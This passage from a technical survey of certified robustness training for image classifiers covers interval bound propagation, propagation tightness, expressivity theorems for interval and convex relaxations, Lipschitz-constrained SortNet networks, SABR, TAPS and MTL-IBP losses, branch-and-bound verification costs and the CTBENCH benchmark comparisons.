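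The smoothing results support the idea that a rough loss harms training on tight bounds, but smoothing removes only part of the deficit at large radii. Balauca and colleagues say there may be other causes, and suggest that large perturbations require the stronger regularisation IBP provides. The evidence about discontinuity in particular rests mainly on PGPE and very small networks, because RGS does not account for jumps.

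Training with tighter bounds takes far more computation than IBP. The five-layer CIFAR-10 network took about an hour to train with IBP on one graphics card. With CROWN and RGS, it took 16 minutes per pass on eight cards, or roughly 350 times as much computation over 160 passes. Some PGPE runs took more than a week on eight cards for a network of a few thousand weights. A wider five-layer network trained with CROWN and RGS certified 59.34% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for a seven-layer network of 17 million weights trained with IBP. But CROWN was too slow to train the seven-layer network, on which newer methods that combine adversarial attacks with interval bounds reached 63.24%.

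### Propagation tightness: how IBP tightens its own bounds

The research so far explains why tight relaxations are hard to train on. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* studies why bounds as loose as IBP's can work so well. It defines propagation tightness, τ, as the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. τ equals 1 when the interval bounds are exact and approaches 0 as they loosen.

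The theory starts with deep linear networks, which have several affine layers and no ReLUs. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the smallest box has radius |W₂W₁|ε and IBP's box has radius |W₂||W₁|ε, both summed over the inputs. IBP's box can be larger because IBP again loses the cancellation. If the earlier example has a weight w between 0 and 1 on the second input and no ReLUs, its output is (x₁ + wx₂) + (x₁ − wx₂) = 2x₁. The true radius is 2ε and IBP's is 2ε(1 + w), so τ = 1/(1 + w), which rises from ½ to 1 as w falls from 1 to 0.

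In a two-layer linear network, τ equals 1 only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If no weight is zero, the signs of any three entries in a 2×2 submatrix of W₂W₁ then determine the sign of the fourth. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the matrix's 100 signs can be chosen independently.

Random weights are far from this condition. With a hidden layer of d units, each output adds up d terms of random sign. Their sum grows like √d, but the sum of their absolute values grows like d, so τ is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 at a width of 500. Each further pair of layers multiplies the limit on τ by a similar factor, so a six-layer linear network of that width starts with τ below 0.0002. Tightness therefore falls slowly with width and exponentially with depth. Scaling all the weights down shrinks both boxes equally, so the smaller initial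 weights of Shi and colleagues keep the intervals from growing but leave τ unchanged.

IBP training raises τ. For deep linear networks, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that, under certain conditions, a small gradient step on the extra loss caused by the perturbation cannot reduce τ. The main condition is that changing the weights affects IBP's box proportionally more than it affects the smallest box. The example above meets this condition because changing w affects only IBP's box.

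For ReLU networks, the paper computes τ for a ball around each image so small that no unit switches on or off within it. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to 0.05. The table gives results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The accuracy figures for COLT, which uses no interval bounds, come from earlier publications.

| Training | ε | Tightness τ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
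|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At 8/255, the interval bounds are nearly exact on the IBP-trained network. The tightness scores at the start of this section are for an ordinarily trained network, and they don't predict how tight a bound will be on a network trained with that bound. IBP training can change the network until the interval bounds are almost exact, so by the end it is minimising something close to the true worst-case loss, on a loss surface that is easy to optimise.

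Restricting the weights lowers standard accuracy. At 8/255, the IBP network's standard accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the COLT network's, but its certified accuracy is 4.3 points higher. At 2/255, it is behind by more than 15 points in standard accuracy and 9.4 in certified accuracy. The restriction removes more correct answers than the tight bounds can certify. This helps explain why the radius matters. When the ball is large, other bounds are too loose to be of much use, so the restriction is worth the lost accuracy, but when the ball is small, the network loses accuracy for tightness that isn't needed.

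The same restriction affects the choice of architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images certified by IBP peaked at seven layers and fell in deeper networks, although deeper networks can represent more functions. Extra width kept helping, with diminishing returns, up to 16 times the standard width. A calculation for linear networks suggests why narrow layers are a problem. If high-dimensional images vary in only 100 directions, a layer of 100 units can compress and reconstruct them perfectly. But after reconstruction, the smallest box that contains all possible outputs is about eight times as wide as the input box, and IBP's box is about 64 times as wide.

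Doubling the width of the seven-layer network barely changed IBP's certified accuracy on test images, which rose from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and fell from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255. A wider network can make up for only a little of the flexibility the weights lose when training forces the interval bounds to be nearly exact.

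## 2020–2025: which functions each kind of bound can certify

Training with IBP tightens a network's interval bounds but lowers its accuracy. Larger or better-trained networks might avoid this loss, or it may be that no accurate network has tight interval bounds. Several groups tried to settle this by proving which networks exist, whether or not training can find them.

### Interval bounds can approximate any continuous function's range

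Different networks can compute the same function, and intervals may be exact on one and loose on another. Take the function that equals 1 for x below 0, equals 0 for x above 1 and falls in a straight line between them. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [−1, 1], the function's true range is [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation gives [−1, 2] when the function is written as a difference of two ReLUs, but exactly [0, 1] for the nested version.

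Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) use the same function in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* to motivate a general theorem. Let f be any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let δ be any positive error. Then some ReLU network has interval bounds that satisfy, on every box in the region,

[min f + δ, max f − δ] ⊆ interval bounds ⊆ [min f − δ, max f + δ].

A box can shrink to a single point, so this network also computes f to within δ.

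The theorem applies directly to classifiers. Suppose a complete verifier certifies a trained network on a set of test images. The smallest margin over each ball is positive, so we can choose a δ below all these margins. Applying the theorem to each class's lead over its best rival then gives another network, which can be certified on the same images using interval bounds alone. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't produce such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed to find suitable weights.

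Their construction has four steps:

1. Cut the range of f into slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus a sum of functions that each stay between 0 and δ/2.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, find the grid-aligned blocks on which f lies above the slice. Give each block a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the block and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
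4. Add up the slice's bumps, clip the sum at 1 and multiply it by δ/2.

Clipping with min(s, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s) keeps the interval for each slice within [0, δ/2], however many bumps overlap. The blocks must come in every size because a box may span many grid cells. If f is well above a slice throughout the box, some block contains the whole box, and that block's bump has the exact interval [1, 1]. If f is well below the slice throughout the box, every bump has the interval [0, 0]. Errors arise only in the two slices nearest the minimum of f and the two nearest its maximum, so neither bound is off by more than δ.

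With m inputs, each bump takes a manageable 10m − 3 ReLUs, or 7,837 for an MNIST digit. But there are too many possible blocks to manage. Even with only two grid steps per pixel, there are 3^784, or about 10^374.

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues reduced each bump to 4m + 2 ReLUs and extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. Their networks still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They showed that no efficient procedure can produce such a network for every function, unless P = NP.

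The proof starts from the simpler task of estimating a network's range over all inputs in [0, 1]^m to within δ, where the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. When δ is at least ½, [½, ½] is always an acceptable answer. For any smaller δ, the task is NP-hard. The proof again encodes a logical formula as a network, this time with a maximum above ½ + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most ½ − δ if none does. An efficient way to convert any network into one with accurate interval bounds would solve this task, since one pass of interval propagation through the converted network would give the estimate. The same argument applies to any other bound that takes polynomial time to compute.

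We can infer little from either theorem about the networks that gradient descent finds. The existence proof allows networks of any size, while training uses one of fixed and modest size. Extra width doesn't seem to be enough in practice, since doubling it barely changed IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The hardness result is a worst-case result about arbitrary functions over the whole input region, but in training the bounds need to be good only around images, and the function can be chosen.

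### Three points that defeat interval bounds

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their smallest example has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so balls of any radius below 1 around them don't overlap. They prove that no ReLU network allows intervals to certify all three points at every radius below 1.

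Suppose some network f did. It would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Their main theorem shows that if a network takes the same value at two different inputs, the interval bounds include this value on some smaller interval that reaches neither input. Here, the bounds include 0 on an interval strictly inside (−1, 1), so the certificate for the point 0 fails at some radius below 1.

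A family of small networks illustrates both this result and the existence theorem. For s between 0 and 1, let

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − s) − k·ReLU(−x − s), with k = 1/(1 − s).

This function equals 1 between −s and s, then falls linearly on each side, crossing zero at −1 and 1. It therefore classifies all three points correctly at every radius below 1. On the ball [−r, r] around 0, with r greater than s, each ReLU can reach r − s, but at opposite ends of the ball. Interval bounds are computed as if both reached it at once, so the lower bound on f is 1 − 2k(r − s), which is positive only when r is less than (1 + s)/2.

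| s | Slope k | True robust radius at 0 | Intervals certify radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1 | 0.99 |

For any radius below 1, some network in this family has an interval certificate at that radius, as the existence theorem guarantees, but no single network has certificates at all such radii. In the theorem, the choice of network depends on an error δ that is fixed in advance. As the radius approaches 1, the smallest value of f over the ball approaches 0, so any fixed δ eventually becomes too large for a certificate.

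Benchmarks test a single radius. If the balls around differently labelled images don't touch at that radius, some continuous function equals 1 on all the balls of one class and −1 on all the others. Approximating it with δ = ½ gives a network that interval bounds can certify on every image. Mirman and colleagues write that "non-trivial datasets can not be classified by interval-provable networks" and offer this as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of trained networks. Their theorem supports this claim only if the certificates must hold at every radius up to the point where the balls touch, so it does not explain low accuracy at a smaller fixed radius, such as 8/255 on well-separated images.

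The table suggests one difficulty for training. A slope of 1 is enough for true robustness, but in this family the interval proof requires a much steeper function as the radius grows, so gradient descent would have to find sharp transitions in the narrow gaps between balls.

The same paper proves a stricter limit for networks with one hidden layer. The points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, intervals cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points for any such network. At α = 0.1, the limit starts at 25 points, even though the balls cover only a tenth of the line. A ReLU that turns on near one point stays on for every point further in that direction, so the interval widths accumulate. Further layers can clip these sums, as in the bump construction. The limit holds however the shallow network is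 trained, but certified image classifiers usually have several hidden layers.

### Exact bounds, in one dimension and in several

Intervals can come arbitrarily close to the true range of any continuous function, so tighter relaxations can too. The methods differ in this respect only when the bounds must be exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, have at least one network whose bounds are exact on every box. In the table, "yes" means that every function of the given kind has such a network. DeepPoly here uses the same lower slope, 0 or 1, for all unstable units.

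| Kind of function | IBP | DeepPoly | Triangle relaxation | Joint relaxation of a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, always rising or always falling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, convex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, any shape | No | Open | Open | Yes |
| Several inputs, convex and rising in each | No | No | No | – |

Interval bounds can handle an increasing function because it is a sum of clipped ramps. The ramps all reach their lowest values at one end of the input interval and their highest at the other, so adding their intervals gives the exact range of the sum. Interval bounds fail on |x|, which takes the same value at x and −x.

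The function |x| on [−1, 1] also shows how the linear relaxations differ. When it is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), intervals give [0, 2], while DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the exact range, [0, 1]. When it is written as 2·ReLU(x) − x, the same DeepPoly relaxation gives the lower bound −x, which has a minimum of −1. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, −x and x, and the larger of the two is never below 0.

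A convex function of one input with n bends can be written as a linear term plus n ReLUs, each opening to the left or right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2^n combinations of directions, while DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact only if the ReLUs open away from the minimum. Baader and colleagues suggest that the triangle relaxation's greater freedom could lead to better networks if training could overcome the optimisation difficulties of tight bounds, but they ran no training experiments.

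With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

For x and y in [0, 1], the triangle's upper line gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. No other ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof uses a tiny square centred on the line x = y, chosen so that every ReLU in the network is either stable or switches exactly on that line. Within the square, the network's triangle bounds are no tighter than those of the one-ReLU formula, whose upper bound is too high by half the square's side length. A larger network may confine this error to smaller squares, but it can't remove it.

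A certificate needs only a positive margin, so a trained network can be certified without exact bounds. The result matters more during training. IBP training at 8/255 makes interval bounds nearly exact, but a function as basic as the larger of two features is hard to bound exactly under every relaxation commonly used for training. A network trained this way would have to avoid such functions or use many more units to compute them.

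### Relaxing a whole layer at once

The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studied relaxations that treat several units jointly. The strongest of these that handles one layer at a time takes the convex hull of all the layer's inputs and outputs together.

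This solves the problem with max(x, y), which the network computes as y + z, where z = ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the joint relaxation includes the constraint z ≤ 1 − y, so y + z is at most 1. The relaxation is also exact on every other box, because max(x, y) is linear in y and z. An earlier method that only groups unstable units still gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square, because the network has only one unstable unit.

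With more layers, the limit returns. Mao and colleagues give an example with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The sum of u₁ and u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive, and the true minimum of f is 1. The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), so any convex region that contains all possible pairs must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where f equals 0. The relaxation of the later layers starts from this convex region and cannot exclude the midpoint, so its lower bound on f is at most 0. Multiplying f by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

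Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the limit either. Inserting enough identity layers between the two halves of the network ensures that no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both. The limit therefore applies to any method that jointly relaxes a fixed fraction of the layers, unless that fraction is all of them.

Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any continuous piecewise linear function and any single input region, some network computes the function on that region and has exact bounds under the layer-wide relaxation. They construct it by clipping a network's output to the function's true minimum and maximum on the region, so these values must be known in advance.

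They contrast this with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on max(x, y), but that failure is in bounding one network exactly on every box. For a single region, clipping makes even interval bounds exact. On the unit square, for example, 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) equals max(x, y), and intervals give its exact range, [0, 1]. The stronger evidence for joint relaxations is that they bound max(x, y) exactly on all boxes with the same network.

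Joint relaxations might also help complete verifiers. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues analyse, branch and bound never needs more cases with the layer-wide relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer, though each case takes more computation. Mao and colleagues also propose training on joint relaxations but leave practical methods to future work. Their theorems show that suitable weights exist, but such weights can be hard to find, as training on tight single-neuron bounds has already shown.

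### Networks whose outputs cannot change too fast

Another approach builds the bound into the architecture. A function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. Each margin then changes by at most 2ε, because both of its logits can change. If every margin on the unperturbed image exceeds 2ε, the network is certifiably robust on that image, and checking this takes one ordinary forward pass.

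Requiring the absolute values of the weights into each unit to add up to at most 1 makes an ordinary network 1-Lipschitz. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind CROWN, prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that this constraint can severely limit the certified radius. Suppose the label is the logical "or" of d inputs, each 0 or 1. Any two different points are at distance 1, so a certified radius of ½ is possible in principle. But for some dataset labelled this way, no ordinary network with this constraint can certify every point at a radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for 784 inputs.

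The theorem is easiest to see for a single unit, whose d inputs share a total weight of 1. At least one input therefore has a weight of at most 1/d, and switching it on hardly changes the output. The theorem covers networks of any depth and width with any 1-Lipschitz activation function. No permitted weights do better, so gradient descent cannot find a network that exceeds the limit.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum with a distance:

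y = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

The distance from x to a fixed point can't change by more than x moves, so a network made of these units is 1-Lipschitz for any values of w and b. Setting every wᵢ and b to −c, for a large enough c, gives y = maxᵢ xᵢ, which is the logical "or" when the inputs are 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of distance units can represent any logical function of such inputs.

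These networks can also certify the set of three points that intervals cannot. Let the positive class's logit be −|x| and the negative class's logit be −min(|x − 2|, |x + 2|). Both are 1-Lipschitz, and a few layers of distance units can compute them on any bounded range. The margin is 2 at each of the three points, so one network certifies all of them at every radius below 1.

Finding good weights is harder than showing that they exist, because a maximum passes its gradient to only one input. Training therefore uses the ℓp distance, which depends on every input, and raises p towards infinity. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) found that the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is large enough, works poorly while p is small. The paper instead combines a scaled cross-entropy loss with a hinge loss that applies only to correctly classified images.

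Zhang and colleagues introduced SortNet, which generalises the distance unit. Each unit shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum, with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. When ρ = 0, only the largest value counts, so the unit computes an ℓ∞ distance. Training avoids sorting by dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest, which on average equals the weighted sum. One pass over CIFAR-10 takes 13 to 14 seconds on a single graphics card.

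The table compares SortNet's certified accuracy with that of the retuned IBP networks in *CTBENCH*.

| Dataset and ε | SortNet | Retuned IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.28% |

SortNet's clearest lead over IBP is at 8/255, where it certifies about five percentage points more images. In the SortNet paper, it also beat IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where IBP reached 91.79%, but better tuning has since removed that lead. At 2/255, methods that combine attacks with interval bounds are well ahead of both SortNet and IBP. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that Lipschitz bounds are most effective against ℓ2 perturbations, although the result at 8/255 shows that they can also be competitive in ℓ∞.

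The approach requires a special architecture, so it cannot certify an existing ReLU network. The SortNet models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are stacks of fully connected layers with 5,120 units each. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, SortNet certified 9.54% of images, against 8.73% for Xu and colleagues' fused CROWN-IBP, and a smaller version also beat their result in 1/22 of the training time. These larger models still rely partly on intervals, because they add an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on top of the SortNet layers, which is certified with IBP.

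## 2022–2026: losses between an attack and the interval bound, compared under equal tuning

For ordinary ReLU networks, the choice in 2021 was mostly between adversarial training, which regularises the weights too little for certification, and IBP, which regularises them too much. Mao and colleagues tested networks of the same design trained each way on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The network trained adversarially with PGD classified 88.67% of unperturbed images correctly and withstood a strong attack on 72.41%, but their verifier could prove almost nothing about it. The verifier could determine whether the IBP-trained network was robust on nearly every image, but that network withstood attacks on only 56.10%.

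A training loss doesn't have to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the guarantee comes from the verifier that checks the finished network. COLT had already used a loss that wasn't an upper bound, but it needed a separate training stage for each layer. From 2022 on, several groups found simpler losses that lie between the loss at an attack point and the loss computed from interval bounds.

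### SABR: intervals on a smaller box

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues published in 2023, computes interval bounds over a small part of the ball. It has one main setting, a number τ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to propagation tightness, which has the same symbol). For each training image, it takes these steps:

1. PGD searches the ball for a harmful input.
2. SABR clips this input so that no pixel differs from the original image by more than (1 − τ)ε. A box of radius τε around the clipped point then fits inside the ball.
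3. Interval propagation runs on that small box, and the training loss is the cross-entropy on the resulting worst-case logits.

The loss is that of adversarial training at τ = 0, where the box is a single point, and that of IBP at τ = 1, where the box is the whole ball. In between, the loss can be too low because the small box may miss the worst input, or too high because the interval bounds on the box may still be loose.

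The earlier example with an adjustable weight w shows what a smaller box does to the regularisation. The network is y = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂), with both inputs in [−ε, ε]. The true maximum is 2ε for every w between 0 and 1, and the interval bound is 2ε(1 + w). An attack that maximises y finds a point with x₁ = ε. On a box of radius τε next to that point, the interval bound is

2ε(1 + τw).

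Each unit of w now adds 2ετ to the bound instead of 2ε, so training removes the second input only if its benefit to the rest of the loss is below 2ετ. With τ = 0.1, a feature needs only a tenth as much benefit to be kept.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also multiplies the interval at every ReLU by 0.8, which weakens the regularisation further.

### TAPS: intervals first, an attack afterwards

TAPS (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) divides the network instead of the input ball. Interval propagation through the early layers produces a box containing all their possible outputs, and PGD then searches this box for the point that maximizes the loss after the remaining layers. The errors from these two steps partly cancel, because the box is larger than the set of actual outputs, which raises the loss, while PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers it.

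COLT also ran attacks on the hidden layers, but it froze the layers before them. TAPS passes gradients from the attack back into the interval bounds, so it can train all the layers together. Because certification requires a positive margin over every wrong class, TAPS also runs a separate attack for each class, which takes a lot of computation. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

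### Mixing the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed that the details of such schemes matter less than a property they call expressivity. A family of losses is expressive if a single number α moves it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1, rising all the way. SABR has this property, with τ as α. They also tested three simpler families:

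- MTL-IBP adds the two losses: (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.
- CC-IBP mixes the margins in the same proportions and then takes the cross-entropy.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the losses: (attack loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α.

In the example above, if the loss is simply the bound on y, MTL-IBP gives 2ε(1 + αw), the same as SABR with τ = α. With cross-entropy the methods differ, especially when the interval bounds are very loose. Suppose there are two classes, the attack loss is 0.5, the IBP loss is 50 and α is 0.01. MTL-IBP then gives a loss of about 1.00, CC-IBP 0.73 and Exp-IBP 0.52, so the same α weights the interval bounds very differently in each method.

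On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues got the best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, around 0.01 for CC-IBP and around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, all three did best with α around 0.5. Raising α steadily lowers standard accuracy. Certified accuracy may first rise and then fall, because a little interval loss makes the network easier to verify, while too much makes it misclassify more inputs.

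*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* had included the sum of the two losses as a baseline, with α fixed at 0.5 and layer-by-layer training like COLT's. That baseline certified 26.22% of images at 8/255 using interval bounds, compared with 34.61% for MTL-IBP with the same α and also using interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline's layer-by-layer training and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initial weights and regularisers.

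The table gives the results as first published. IBP here includes Shi and colleagues' changes, and each cell shows standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 25.92% / 17.87% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 46.29% / 33.38% | 25.62% / 17.93% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.85% / 20.46% |
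| TAPS | 75.09% / 61.56% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 28.34% / 20.82% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 28.98% / 22.16% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 37.56% / 26.09% |

At 2/255, the new losses raise both standard and certified accuracy by about ten percentage points compared with IBP. At 8/255, they raise standard accuracy by up to four points but barely increase certified accuracy.

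MTL-IBP's large lead on Tiny ImageNet mostly reflects tuning rather than the loss itself. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves on Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet, it performed about as well as their own three losses.

#### Does a closer estimate of the worst case help?

The SABR and TAPS papers both argued that their losses estimate the true worst-case loss more accurately than IBP does. De Palma and colleagues tested whether a more accurate estimate leads to better networks. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks with SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP at five values of α. They then compared each training loss with a much tighter bound, which they computed by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on every margin of 100 held-out images.

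The networks whose training loss came closest to this bound did not have the best combination of standard and worst-case loss. The best networks came from losses that overestimated the bound at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is firmer, because a loss above an upper bound on the worst case must also exceed the worst case itself, while a loss below that bound may still be accurate. The test suggests that the amount of regularisation is what matters, and that it has to suit the radius and the verifier.

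### Branch and bound after training

Gowal and colleagues could certify most of their networks' robust images with the same interval bounds they had trained on. This no longer works. Mao and colleagues checked networks trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three methods of increasing strength, and also attacked them:

| Training | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound | Withstood attack |
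|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The MTL-IBP network ends up with the most certified images, but interval bounds alone certify only 62 of 10,000 on it. The interval loss is still essential in training because it keeps the number of unstable ReLUs low enough for branch and bound to finish. The verifier could prove almost nothing about the PGD-trained network, which was trained without that loss. For a typical image, between 1.5% and 3.4% of units are unstable on the MTL-IBP network, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% on the IBP network.

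Mao and colleagues try intervals first, then CROWN-IBP, and run branch and bound only on the remaining images, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Modern branch-and-bound verifiers bound each case with linear relaxations similar to CROWN, adding terms that account for the splits already made. They process many cases at once on a graphics card. Kaulen and colleagues ran up to 1,024 cases in parallel.

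Tight relaxations had done badly as training losses but became essential for verification. Verification doesn't require smooth gradients, and it can take minutes on an image that training has to process in a fraction of a second.

The choice of verifier matters little. Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound systems, MN-BaB and OVAL, and their results differed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. Neither system could decide some images. For the MTL-IBP network in the table, the attack failed on 328 images that were not certified, compared with 11 for the IBP network.

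#### The computation per network

Kaulen and colleagues recorded the average verification time per image for the best networks from their 2026 experiments. Multiplied by 10,000 test images, their averages give the following times for one network on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 21 hours | 38 hours | 45 hours |
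| CROWN-IBP | 75 hours | 25 hours | 42 hours |
| SABR | 145 hours | 43 hours | 127 hours |
| MTL-IBP | 132 hours | 33 hours | 104 hours |

Training takes much less time. Mao and colleagues used a smaller card, an Nvidia L4, to train CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 in about 3 hours with IBP, 7 with SABR, 10 with MTL-IBP and 31 with TAPS. Certifying their MTL-IBP network took another 75 hours. For Tiny ImageNet, training took about 19 hours with IBP, 31 with SABR, 42 with MTL-IBP and 78 with TAPS.

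A few hard images take up most of the verification time. Kaulen and colleagues lowered the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which cut the total for an average SABR or MTL-IBP network to about 21 hours. Certified accuracy fell slightly, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of giving verifiers more and more time to gain a few extra certificates.

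### CTBENCH: one codebase and systematic tuning

The published figures come from different code, training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Authors usually tuned their own method and copied older methods' results from earlier papers. To remove these differences, Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one library, CTBENCH, trained them on the same seven-layer convolutional architecture (CNN7) and tuned each one with a grid search.

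CTBENCH also reports two errors in how existing code handled batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics of the current batch of images. Some programs changed these statistics several times within one training step, so the attack and the loss used slightly different networks. Programs that split a large batch into parts to save memory computed separate statistics for each part. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per step, using the full batch.

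| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
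| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

The older methods gain most from equal tuning. At 2/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP each gain about three points of certified accuracy over their originally published results, while SABR and MTL-IBP gain about one. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP gains more than four points and overtakes both SABR and TAPS.

At large radii, most of the newer methods' published lead over IBP in certified accuracy disappears after retuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead falls from 0.47 points to 0.13. Over three training runs, IBP averages 34.99% with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and MTL-IBP averages 35.23% with a standard deviation of 0.18, so it is uncertain which method is better. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP shrinks from 0.52 points to 0.15. At small radii, MTL-IBP still leads IBP by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10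 at 2/255 (10.4 as published) and by 7.9 on Tiny ImageNet (8.2 as published).

The effects of the corrected code and of tuning are hard to separate, because the corrections make new settings possible. Mao and colleagues could roughly separate them in only one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The old settings gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with a published 93.10%, and tuning raised the figure to 93.80%.

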